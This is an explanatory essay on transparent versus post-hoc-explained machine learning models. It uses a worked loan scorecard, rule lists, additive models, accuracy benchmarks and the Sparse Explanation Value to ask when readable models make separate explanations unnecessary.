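# Global and local transparency in machine learning, and when they replace post-hoc explanations

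## Models, outputs and the meaning of transparency

Transparency in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs by examining the model itself. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others contain millions of interacting numbers and are opaque, meaning that a person who can see every number still cannot follow how the model gets from input to output. Some researchers respond to opacity by building models that people can read, while others keep the opaque model and apply a separate method afterwards to explain the model or one of its outputs. Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable models make these post-hoc explanations unnecessary.

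### A model small enough to print

A model is a function from inputs to outputs, with its structure and numbers all fixed. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) takes roughly this definition from statistical learning theory. The measurable variables that make up an input are its features. The numbers inside the model are its parameters, and training produces the model from a set of past examples. For a lender, an input is one applicant, a feature might be the applicant's number of late payments, and the output is a decision to lend or not.

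The card below is a complete model of this kind.

| Feature | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | under two years | 10 |
| Credit history | two to five years | 25 |
| Credit history | over five years | 40 |
| Late payments | none | 50 |
| Late payments | one | 30 |
| Late payments | two or more | 10 |
| Debt ratio | high | 5 |
| Debt ratio | medium | 20 |
| Debt ratio | low | 30 |

The lender adds the points for the three features and accepts every applicant who reaches 80. An applicant with a credit history of under two years, one late payment and a medium debt ratio gets 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 points, so the lender refuses. The parameters are the nine point values and the cut-off of 80. The output is the refusal, and the total of 60 is an intermediate value.

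We assume the point values come from training on past loans, so the card is a machine learning model rather than a rule of thumb written by a credit officer, although nobody could tell this by looking at it.

The card is invented, but its form is ordinary. Models that add up a few step-shaped contributions, one per feature, are the most common type in financial risk scoring, according to Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights the features and sums them. As Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes, the company gives interpretability as a reason for the choice, and its features include binned values for the age of accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Training can also produce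 whole-number points directly. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes a card trained on the records of 150,000 borrowers. The procedure selected five features, and a lender using the result would flag anyone with 10 points or more as high-risk. (Points count against the borrower on that card, and for the applicant on the one above.)

### How the model works, and what else it can tell

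Lipton wrote his paper because researchers kept calling their models interpretable without stating what they meant. He found that they used the word for two different ideas. Transparency is about how a model works, while post-hoc explanation is about what other information people can get from it.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model or its output that a separate method produces afterwards. It can be useful without describing the model's mechanism. A program that classifies a tumour as malignant might display earlier tumours that the model treats as similar, and a doctor could learn from them without knowing how the model calculated its answer. Lipton compares this with the way people explain their own decisions, since the process that produces their reasons may well differ from the process that produced the decision.

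He splits transparency into three levels, according to what a person is trying to understand.

Simulatability concerns the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work out the output by hand in reasonable time. Lipton adds that a large model can require little work to produce one output, which matters for large decision trees. The loan card is easy to simulate because it requires only three look-ups, two additions and a comparison with 80.

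Decomposability requires each input, parameter and step to have a meaning that a person can state. On the loan card, a record with one late payment contributes 30 points towards acceptance, 20 fewer than a clean record. If the lender replaced the debt ratio with an index computed from forty account variables, the arithmetic would be as easy as before, so the card would remain simulatable once someone supplied the index. But the index would mean nothing to the person doing the sum. Lipton also warns against reading too much into parameters that look meaningful. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

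Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This level differs somewhat from the others because a person could know everything about a training procedure and nothing about the particular model it produced. For that reason, *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes understanding the procedure from understanding the resulting model. The definition of transparency given at the outset concerns the finished model, so algorithmic transparency falls mostly outside it.

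A small credit scorecard printed by Poretschkin and Naeven illustrates the gap between a model and its origins. A monthly income of up to 3,000 subtracts 4 points from the applicant's score, an income between 5,000 and 7,000 adds 0, and a missing income adds 2. Anyone can read these values and object to them. But the values come from the records of past borrowers used in training, or from the choices of whoever prepared those records, and the scorecard shows neither.

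### Global and local transparency

Lipton's levels do not specify how much of a model's behaviour a person must understand. A model is globally transparent if a person can understand the whole model, and therefore what it does on any input. It is locally transparent if a person can follow how it reached its output on a given input, even if no one can understand the whole model.

The definitions follow a common distinction in the literature. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines global interpretability as following the entire reasoning that leads to all the possible outcomes, and local interpretability as understanding only the reasons for a specific decision. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) defines local interpretability slightly more broadly, to cover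 both the given input and small deviations from it. The difference matters because a person who has followed one calculation from start to finish does not automatically know what a slightly different input would have produced.

The loan card is both globally and locally transparent. Three features with three values each allow 27 kinds of applicant, and a reader could list them all and find that 12 reach the cut-off and 15 fall short. Following the single refusal takes a few seconds. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that, in general, anyone who can interpret a whole model can also explain a single prediction. The reverse does not hold, because a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches, too many for anyone to survey, while any one applicant passes through perhaps a dozen questions. In *Interpretable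 Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) account for such cases by distinguishing fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, which include models whose predictions people can understand even though they cannot understand the whole model. For tabular data like a lender's, they generally prefer fully interpretable models.

### Explanations that a separate method produces

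Local transparency is a property of the model itself, and is easy to confuse with having a local explanation, which a separate program can produce. Suppose the lender replaces the card with a neural network that has a hundred thousand parameters, and buys a program that reports, for each refusal, which feature counted most against the applicant. The applicant now receives an explanation of one output, but the network has no local transparency because nobody can follow how it reached that output.

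Guidotti and colleagues' survey treats outcome explanation and transparent box design as separate problems. In outcome explanation, a second, comprehensible predictor mimics a black box *b* and provides the explanation of its output for an applicant's record *x*. In transparent box design, there is no *b* to mimic, because the training procedure produces a predictor that people can understand on its own, locally or globally. The survey uses the phrase "locally interpretable" in both cases, which is one source of the confusion. The difference matters in practice because a mimic can be wrong about *b*, so a researcher has to measure its fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with what *b* computes. A person who works through the loan card may make a mistake in the addition, but there is no second model whose fidelity to the card needs to be measured.

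Most post-hoc explanations of single outputs belong to a handful of types.

- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the output. SHAP, a popular method, derives these numbers from game theory.
- A local surrogate model is a simple model that a program fits to the behaviour of the complex one around a single input. The best-known example is the method LIME.
- A counterfactual is a changed version of the input, usually the nearest one, that would have received a different output.
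- A rule, or anchor, is a short list of conditions on the features under which the output stays the same, always or nearly always, however the remaining features vary.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) writes any such method as a function E(*f*, *x*₀), which takes a model *f* and an input *x*₀ and returns an explanation. The notation does not require *f* to be opaque. A lender could compute an attribution or a counterfactual for either the loan card or the neural network.

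The line between reading a model and explaining it afterwards is also less clear than the definitions suggest, as Lipton says of his own division. Molnar gives the example of logistic regression in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the current edition of his textbook. Most people consider logistic regression interpretable by design, but its raw coefficients mean little until they are converted into odds ratios, which happens after training.

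### Transparent to whom, and how far

Researchers conventionally call linear regression and decision trees transparent, and random forests and deep networks opaque. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports this convention and adds that the distinction is not binary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum that runs from models in which a person understands how all the variables jointly relate to each other to models with only a light constraint on their form, such as a requirement that the output rise whenever a certain variable rises.

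Models of the same family can fall at different places on that spectrum, depending on their size. If the loan card grew from three features to three hundred, each line would be as readable as before, but no one could hold the whole card in mind. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough example of any of them may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Molnar would apply the label "entirely interpretable", "if at all", only to very sparse regressions and very short trees.

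Transparency also depends on the reader. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review of about 400 works, defines explainability relative to an audience. Guidotti and colleagues note that readers differ in time and expertise. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple account, a loan officer has time for a longer one, and specialists may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a small one. Even the loan card is transparent only to a person who knows what a debt ratio is and what range "medium" covers. A claim that a model is transparent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader and the time available.

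Some authors use "transparency" differently. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* reserves the word for information about the people and institutions that build and govern a system, and uses "interpretability" for understanding the system itself. Others have disclosure in mind. Rudin counts a secret model as a black box however simple it is. Zhong and colleagues want lenders to give each refused applicant a true reason while keeping the rest of the model confidential, and they call such a model interpretable but not transparent. If a lender locked the loan card in a safe, the card would be undisclosed but not opaque in the sense used here, because anyone who opened the safe could follow it.

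### The claim to test

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, because interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. Her argument relies on the more general claim that the more transparent a model is, the fewer post-hoc explanations it needs.

Some definitions of transparency guarantee that a transparent model needs no post-hoc explanation. *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (2026) defines an intrinsically interpretable model as one whose decision-making people can understand without any additional tool or algorithm, so a model that needed a post-hoc explanation would not qualify. The claim that transparent models need no such explanation is substantive only if transparency means what a person can understand by examining the model, and if that definition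 leaves open whether such understanding answers what people want to know about an output.

The card shows the refused applicant how the total came to 60. It does not show which of the three features is most to blame, or what would have secured the loan. Both answers can be worked out from the card with more arithmetic, though assigning blame also requires deciding whom to compare the applicant with. The arithmetic is trivial for nine point values, but nine thousand would require a program, which begins to resemble a post-hoc method. Philosophically, understanding how the parts of a model depend on one another (objectual understanding) may also differ from understanding why it gave one particular output (understanding-why). The claim that transparency makes added explanations unnecessary also depends on the kind of transparency. A globally transparent model would have to make them unnecessary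 for every applicant, while a locally transparent one would have to do so only for the applicant whose case someone has followed.

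## When a person can understand the whole model

Adding up the refused applicant's 60 points explains one decision. A manager who has to defend the lender's policy will have wider questions, such as whether a high debt ratio always means refusal. Anyone can answer that from the card, but not from refused applications alone, however many there are. A high debt ratio earns 5 points, so the applicant needs 75 from the other two features. Someone with a credit history of over five years and no late payments gets 40 + 50 + 5 = 95 and receives the loan. Someone with two to five years of history and no late payments gets 25 + 50 + 5 = 80, which is just enough. Everyone else with a high debt ratio is refused.

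The same reasoning supports other statements about every possible applicant. No single feature value forces a refusal, since even an applicant with two or more late payments can reach 40 + 10 + 30 = 80. An additional late payment never raises the total. Late payments can move the total by 40 points, credit history by 30 and the debt ratio by 25, so late payments have the largest effect on this card. Only a few kinds of model let a person establish such facts by reading, and each only up to a certain size.

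### Linear models and scorecards

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results: *f*(*x*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ. A person reads one number per feature. Raising *x*₁ by one unit changes the output by *b*₁ whatever the other features are, so each weight describes its feature's effect for every input. In a sparse linear model, most of the weights are zero and the reader can ignore those features. Researchers measure the model's size by counting the nonzero terms.

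A scorecard is a sparse linear model with whole-number weights. Rudin gives one that estimates a person's risk of being arrested within three years of leaving prison. Four of its five terms add a point each, including one for two or more prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. The fifth subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. A table converts the six possible totals, from −1 to 4, into risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A judge can work out from the scorecard that anyone released between 18 and 24 gets a risk of at least 50%, and anyone released at 40 or older gets at most 73.1%, whatever their record.

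That card looks handmade, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the features and the points. It searches whole-number weights between −10 and 10 for the combination that minimises

(average loss on the training examples) + λ × (number of nonzero weights).

The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and λ is the penalty for each term. If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, then with λ = 0.01 another term must cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The search is computationally hard. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier, but Rudin warns that it tends to produce inaccurate cards.

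### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The first rule that fits the input determines the output, and a default applies if no rule fits. The reader checks the conditions in order. The usual measure of a list's size is the number of rules.

Rudin's example is a list of three rules built from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It comes from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the best balance of error and length. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A reader can see that the model never predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or older with three or fewer priors. A reader can also object that it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record, but not for the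 same man once he turns 21.

In a decision tree, every input ends up at exactly one leaf, which holds the output, so a person who has read all the leaves has read the whole model. Researchers count leaves, splits or nodes. (The length of the path to one leaf matters more to someone who wants to follow a single output.)

The choice of form affects which questions are easy. The lender could replace the loan card with this rule list and not one of the 27 decisions would change:

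1. If there are no late payments and the credit history is at least two years, accept.
2. Otherwise, if the history is over five years and the debt ratio is low, accept.
3. Otherwise, if there are no late payments and the debt ratio is medium or low, accept.
4. Otherwise, if there is one late payment, the history is over five years and the debt ratio is medium, accept.
5. Otherwise, if there is one late payment, the history is two to five years and the debt ratio is low, accept.
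6. Otherwise, refuse.

A reader can now answer the manager's question about high debt ratios at a glance, because the first rule has no condition on debt. But it is hard to tell from the list that late payments count for more than debt, or that the refused applicant was 20 points short. A tree of yes-no questions with 11 leaves can also reproduce the 27 decisions. The same function therefore has a size of three features, five rules plus a default, or 11 leaves, depending on how it is written, so comparing a count of rules with a count of leaves would be a mistake.

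*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) derives several of these counts from one idea. It imagines a person building the model from an empty one in simple steps, such as setting one coefficient or adding one split. The model's size is the smallest number of steps needed to build it, which is the number of nonzero coefficients for a linear model and the number of splits for a tree.

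The number of splits in a decision tree doesn't fully capture how easy the tree is to understand. Two trees for telling apart two species of iris each have three splits and misclassify two flowers out of 50. One is easier to understand because its first split already separates most of the flowers correctly, while the other's first split leaves a high error that later splits have to correct.

### Additive models

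Requiring a model to be linear is a severe restriction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model that should depend linearly on age. The risk of reoffending, for instance, should fall with age and then level off.

A generalised additive model allows this by replacing each weight with a curve: *f*(*x*) = *b*₀ + *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*ₚ(*x*ₚ). A person reads one curve per feature. Moving the first feature from *a* to *b* changes the sum by *g*₁(*b*) − *g*₁(*a*), whatever the values of the other features. The loan card is an additive model with three step-shaped curves. If *b*₀ is −80, the lender accepts whenever the sum is zero or more.

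A given change in a feature has a constant effect on the sum, but not always on the final output. Replacing a high debt ratio with a low one adds 25 points for every applicant, but it changes the decision only for those who previously had between 55 and 79 points. Similarly, in models that convert the sum into a probability, the same shift in the sum changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%.

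The number of curves is the natural measure of an additive model's size, but even a single curve can be hard to read. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), a popular kind of additive model, build their curves from many small decision trees. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these curves are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. In an EBM trained on Titanic passengers, Koike found it difficult to see any underlying trend in the curves for age and fare.

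### Where reading the whole model fails

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. An additive model with 60 curves is far beyond that, although some questions about it remain easy to answer. The highest total any applicant could reach is the sum of the highest points on the curves, provided the features can vary independently. A program can add up 60 maxima instantly, so the lender could still prove that no single feature value forces a refusal, even though nobody could keep the whole model in mind.

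Features without a clear meaning cause a different problem. If the lender used the index computed from forty account variables, a manager could prove that an index above some value always lowers an applicant's score by 25 points, but still not know which applicants this affects.

Interactions are harder to handle because representing them makes the model larger. Suppose a high debt ratio predicted default only among applicants with short credit histories. The loan card cannot represent this because it gives everyone with a high debt ratio the same 5 points. The lender would need to replace the six lines for history and debt with a table of nine cells, one for each combination. Modellers do the equivalent by adding pair terms such as *g*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), which a reader can inspect as contour maps. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from three with three features to 435 with thirty.

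Pair terms mattered a great deal in one of Koike's experiments, which used 17,379 records of bicycle rentals. A linear model had a root mean squared error of 141.9, an EBM with one curve per feature had an error of 99.8, and an EBM with pair terms had an error of 49.4. Koike attributes the gap to strong interactions, which seem likely in such data because the hour of the day probably affects rentals differently on a Tuesday than on a Sunday. However, the default setting allows five pair terms per feature. With 13 features, that means about 65 contour maps in addition to the 13 curves, and it is doubtful that anyone could understand such a model as a whole.

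Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a single hill or valley. With fifteen of these terms, the error is 66.0, which recovers much of the lost accuracy, and a patient reader could still get through them all.

Even a small model with meaningful features can mislead, because the weight on one feature depends on which others the model includes. In Lipton's flu example, old and immune-deficient people are at greater risk and may also be more likely to get vaccinated. If the model leaves out age and immune deficiency, the weight on vaccination can become positive, as though the vaccine raised the risk of flu.

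Bertsimas and colleagues give a similar numerical example. They predict a child's age from height and weight, which both rise with age and have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, on normalised scales. The negative weight term means that, of two children of the same height, the model predicts a lower age for the heavier one. A reader who looked only at that term would wrongly conclude that heavier children are younger. The complete model has a mean squared error of 0.25. With the weight term alone, the error is 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no features. A person who reads the terms for correlated features one at a time can therefore misunderstand a model even when all of it is visible.

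### From full transparency to light constraints

Developers produce most of these models by constraining the training procedure. Rudin mentions sparsity, additivity, causal structure, physical laws and monotonicity (the output only rises, or only falls, as a given feature increases). The more of these constraints a model obeys, the closer it tends to be to the fully transparent end of her spectrum.

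Even a light constraint can tell a person something about how a model treats every input. If the lender used a neural network that could never raise the score when late payments increased, a manager would know that this held for every applicant. The manager would not know how much another late payment would lower the score, or how late payments combine with debt. The loan card supports the same statement about late payments, along with others that this constraint does not provide. Global understanding can therefore be partial, and developers would be more informative if they listed which statements about all inputs a person can verify than if they labeled the model interpretable.

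Rudin holds that the right constraints differ between domains, so interpretability can have no all-purpose definition. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, accept that interpretability depends on the user, but try to confine that dependence to the first step, in which a developer writes down premises about the intended user. Everything after that is derived formally.

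One proposal sets out three premises for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The model must use each concept as the user does, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the model may combine them only in ways the user can process. The proposal then restates each premise as a symmetry, which is a kind of change to the input that must leave some property the same. For example, if a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the classification. The loan card meets this requirement because two applicants with the same history, late payments and debt ratio always get the same total, wherever they live.

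Each symmetry then becomes an inequality that measures how far a model violates it. Developers can penalise violations during training, which encourages the symmetry but doesn't guarantee it, or choose an architecture that makes violations impossible.

Barbiero and colleagues compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different but consistent geometry. Separating the premises from the mathematics lets two people who disagree about whether a model is interpretable check whether they disagree about the user or about the mathematics. It does not show how much a given user can understand. Barbiero and colleagues note that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, but it would take experiments to find out whether a loan officer can process one with twelve.

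### What global transparency costs in accuracy

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) is the largest comparison of readable models. It tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. The task was regression (predicting a number) in 137 of the datasets and yes-or-no classification in the other 79. The study limited trees to a depth of six on the grounds that deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A tree of depth six can still have 64 leaves, so some of the models compared may have been too large for most people to understand as a whole.

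For regression, they found a clear order. EBMs came first, even though the search allowed them at most two interaction terms. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and its difference from EBMs was not statistically significant in direct comparisons. Linear models were near the bottom. For classification, they found no stable order. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods overlapped so much that nothing about a dataset reliably predicted which would perform best. Deciding which loan applicants to accept is a classification problem, so a lender may lose little accuracy by choosing the type of model its staff find easiest to read.

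Within a family of models, simpler models were often almost as accurate as more complex ones. LASSO, a version of linear regression that penalises nonzero weights, used fewer terms than ordinary linear regression without a significant loss of accuracy. An algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate, though it took about a hundred times as long to train.

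Symbolic regression is a clearer example of a drawback. It ranked lower on larger datasets, and tripling the training time on ten of them made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's preference for short formulas, which stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones.

They compared readable models only with one another, which leaves open how much accuracy a lender would gain from an opaque model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question more directly. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for such data. An opaque model may still be more accurate on a particular dataset.

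### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin explains that the loss in accuracy is often small because many datasets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives the usual definition of a Rashomon set. Given a family of models and a tolerance θ, the set contains every model in the family whose expected loss is within θ of the lowest achievable. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the family in this set.

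Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin replies that Breiman's own Rashomon effect undermines this belief. Suppose the models are polynomials of some high degree, and the set of accurate ones includes every function within a certain distance of one of them. Some functions within that distance are smoother, and if the distance is large enough, some of these will be polynomials of lower degree, which are simpler and also accurate.

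She argues that noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. When outcomes are partly random, complex models do worse on new data, so the analyst tends to choose a simpler family, and a larger share of the models in that family belong to the set. Loan repayment is noisy because two people with identical records may behave differently.

Credit scoring also supplies some of Rudin's best evidence. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that his models with 27 to 36 features all performed equally well on test data, and that adjusting for interactions did not improve them. The resulting scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network, which had 2,000 connection weights and was built from the same data. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then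 explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model won a prize.

But Hoadley's "Fat Scorecard" had 27 features, far more than the loan card. While each line may have been readable, a person would have struggled to keep the whole model in mind. His result shows that the additive form did not reduce performance on that data, but a card with only three or five features might have done worse.

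Rudin's most famous example is also weaker than it looks, because it does not test a simple model against the best opaque one. The three-rule CORELS list is about as accurate in Broward County as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. This shows that most of those inputs added little. But COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and Rudin suspects from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it.

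She adds that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from engineers who could read the models, spot faults in the data and suggest better features. A benchmark on fixed datasets cannot measure that benefit.

Rudin's argument requires noise, and she accepts that it may not hold to the same extent in computer vision and language, where there is little noise (a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair) and very complex networks dominate. It also requires that simple models be able to approximate the complex ones. On the bicycle data, single-feature curves could not, and their error was twice that of the model with pair terms. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose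 accuracy where interactions among several features dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly on small datasets. Unlike on the bicycle data, a simple model came close on Koike's diabetes data, which has 70,692 records. A linear model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 82.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for an EBM with pair terms.

A large benchmark provides the strongest evidence on the other side. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 tabular datasets, kept the 51 that met its standards, and rated 16 kinds of model with the Elo system from chess. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, were strong contenders. The best neural networks matched or beat them once the researchers had tuned the networks and combined several versions of each, and pretrained networks led on small datasets. Pipelines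 that combined different kinds of model did best, and nobody could read such a pipeline as a whole. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, but a readable model that lost every comparison by a tenth of a percentage point would get the same rating as one that lost by ten points. The opaque models' success in this ranking is therefore compatible with Rudin's view that the differences on noisy problems tend to be small.

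A lender can calculate the price of interpretability, as Bertsimas and colleagues define it, on its own data instead of relying on averages over other people's. It finds the most accurate model of each size and checks how the error falls as the size grows. If the error stops falling after five terms, a five-term card is as accurate as larger models of the same form. The lender would then need to train only one opaque model on the same records to find out how much accuracy it loses by using that form.

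## When a person can follow the model on one input

A decision tree can be too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, yet its decision about a single applicant can still be easy to follow. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability has two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

### Counting the steps for one input

A tree that is ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 leaves. Reading the whole tree then means reading 1,023 questions, but following it for one loan applicant takes at most ten. Each extra level can double the number of leaves but adds only one question to the longest path, so a tree twenty levels deep could have more than a million leaves and still take a loan officer only a few minutes per applicant. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition restrict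 the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. By almost any standard, a person could answer twenty questions in reasonable time but could not read a tree with a million leaves.

A loan officer who follows one path also learns the model's output for everyone else who would answer the questions on that path in the same way.

Slack and colleagues proposed a finer measure than the length of the path. They rewrote the prediction code of several standard models in plain Python and counted every operation the program performed on a given input. In a tree, each question takes three operations: fetching a value from memory, checking whether the node is a leaf, and making the comparison. The leaf adds two more. In their example, one input reaches its leaf after five questions, which takes 17 operations, and another reaches its leaf in the same tree after ten, which takes 32. A model can therefore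 be more transparent locally for one person than for another. Logistic regression and neural networks, unlike trees, perform the same number of operations on every input.

Like logistic regression, the loan card takes the same few steps for every applicant. The rule list makes the same 27 decisions, but, like a tree, it takes more checks for some applicants than for others. An applicant with no late payments and a credit history of at least two years satisfies the first rule after two checks. The refused applicant, with a history of under two years, one late payment and a medium debt ratio, fails all five rules, which takes seven checks if the reader stops checking each rule at its first unmet condition. The amount of work therefore depends on how the lender writes the model down as well as on the applicant.

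A model can also be clear as a whole but hard to follow on one input. Suppose the lender forecasts each applicant's debt one day at a time for ten years. Each day it adds interest and expected spending, subtracts any payment due, and refuses the applicant if the forecast ever passes a fixed limit. The rule fits in a sentence, and a manager can prove from it that, for every applicant, a larger payment never raises the forecast on any day. But a single forecast takes about 3,650 rounds of arithmetic, too many for the manager to follow by hand. In the user study by Slack and colleagues, participants failed on the largest neural networks, which needed only about 100 operations.

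### The fewest features that account for one output

A short path can still give an applicant too long an explanation. Some of its questions may have made no difference to the output, and even ten relevant facts may be more than the applicant can use. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore measure decision sparsity, the smallest number of features needed to account for one output, however many the model uses. They argue that individuals care about the decisions made about them, so a lender should aim for sparse explanations, not necessarily sparse models.

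Their measure, the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), requires a baseline, meaning a reference case with which to compare the applicant. The baseline has to receive the opposite output, and Sun and colleagues build it from typical values, such as the average of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. Let *f* equal 1 when the lender refuses and 0 when it accepts. Let *x* be a refused applicant and *r* an accepted baseline. The measure has two variants:

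SEV⁻ = the smallest number of features in *x* that must take their values from *r* before *f* becomes 0

SEV⁺ = the smallest number of features in *r* that must take their values from *x* before *f* becomes 1

Formally, a string *b* of *p* zeros and ones describes each mixture of the two cases, where *p* is the number of features. A 1 means that the feature keeps the applicant's value and a 0 means that it takes the baseline's value. The mixture is *x*_b = *b* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *b*) ⊙ *r*, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. Then

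SEV⁻ = min over *b* of (number of zeros in *b*), subject to *f*(*x*_b) = 0

SEV⁺ = min over *b* of (number of ones in *b*), subject to *f*(*x*_b) = 1

The baseline for the loan card is an applicant with two to five years of history, no late payments and a medium debt ratio, who gets 25 + 50 + 20 = 95 points and receives the loan. The refused applicant also has a medium debt ratio, so only two features differ and there are four mixtures to check.

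| Credit history | Late payments | Debt ratio | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under two years (applicant) | one (applicant) | medium | 60 | refuse |
| two to five years (baseline) | one (applicant) | medium | 75 | refuse |
| under two years (applicant) | none (baseline) | medium | 80 | accept |
| two to five years (baseline) | none (baseline) | medium | 95 | accept |

Changing the late payments alone reverses the refusal, so SEV⁻ is 1. Changing the credit history alone leaves the applicant five points short. SEV⁺ is also 1, because giving the baseline applicant one late payment lowers the total from 95 to 75. An applicant with one late payment can still be approved, since one who also has over five years of history and a low debt ratio gets 100 points.

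The two variants differ when an applicant has several weaknesses or only just enough to be refused. Someone with under two years of history, two or more late payments and a high debt ratio gets 25 points. The late payments alone would get the baseline applicant refused, so SEV⁺ is 1, but clearing them raises this applicant's score only to 65, so SEV⁻ is 2. Someone with the same short history and high debt ratio but no late payments gets 65 points. Correcting either weakness is enough for a loan, so SEV⁻ is 1, but neither alone would get the baseline applicant refused, so SEV⁺ is 2. Of the 15 kinds of applicant refused under the card, 13 have an SEV⁻ of 1 and the other two have 2.

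For larger models, a program searches the mixtures in order of size. To find SEV⁻, it first changes each feature on its own, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops as soon as the output changes. The search therefore takes longer when more changes are needed. FICO's credit data has 23 features, which gives 23 single changes, 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three, out of more than eight million mixtures. On this data, Sun and colleagues capped the search at six changes. The program explained about 63% of the outputs of a boosted-tree model within a second, but the slowest took 69 seconds.

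### What common models score

Sun and colleagues computed both values for logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network with two layers of 128 nodes. They had not trained any of these models with decision sparsity in mind. The neural network's averages are typical in how much they depend on the data.

| Dataset | Prediction | Features | Mean SEV⁺ | Mean SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
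| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | 7 | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 14 | 2.97 | 1.21 |
| MIMIC-III | death in hospital after intensive care | 14 | 4.27 | 1.21 |
| German Credit | risk of default | 20 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| FICO | payment at least 90 days late | 23 | 1.01 | 2.83 |

The network uses up to 20 features on the German Credit data, yet changing one or two of them is usually enough to reverse a prediction of default. In intensive care, a typical patient needs about four abnormal values before the network predicts death, but correcting one of them usually reverses the prediction. On the FICO data, by contrast, one bad value is enough for the network to classify the baseline borrower as a bad risk, while a borrower it already classifies as a bad risk needs nearly three corrections to reverse the prediction. With boosted trees on the same data, the number of corrections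 needed is 3.58.

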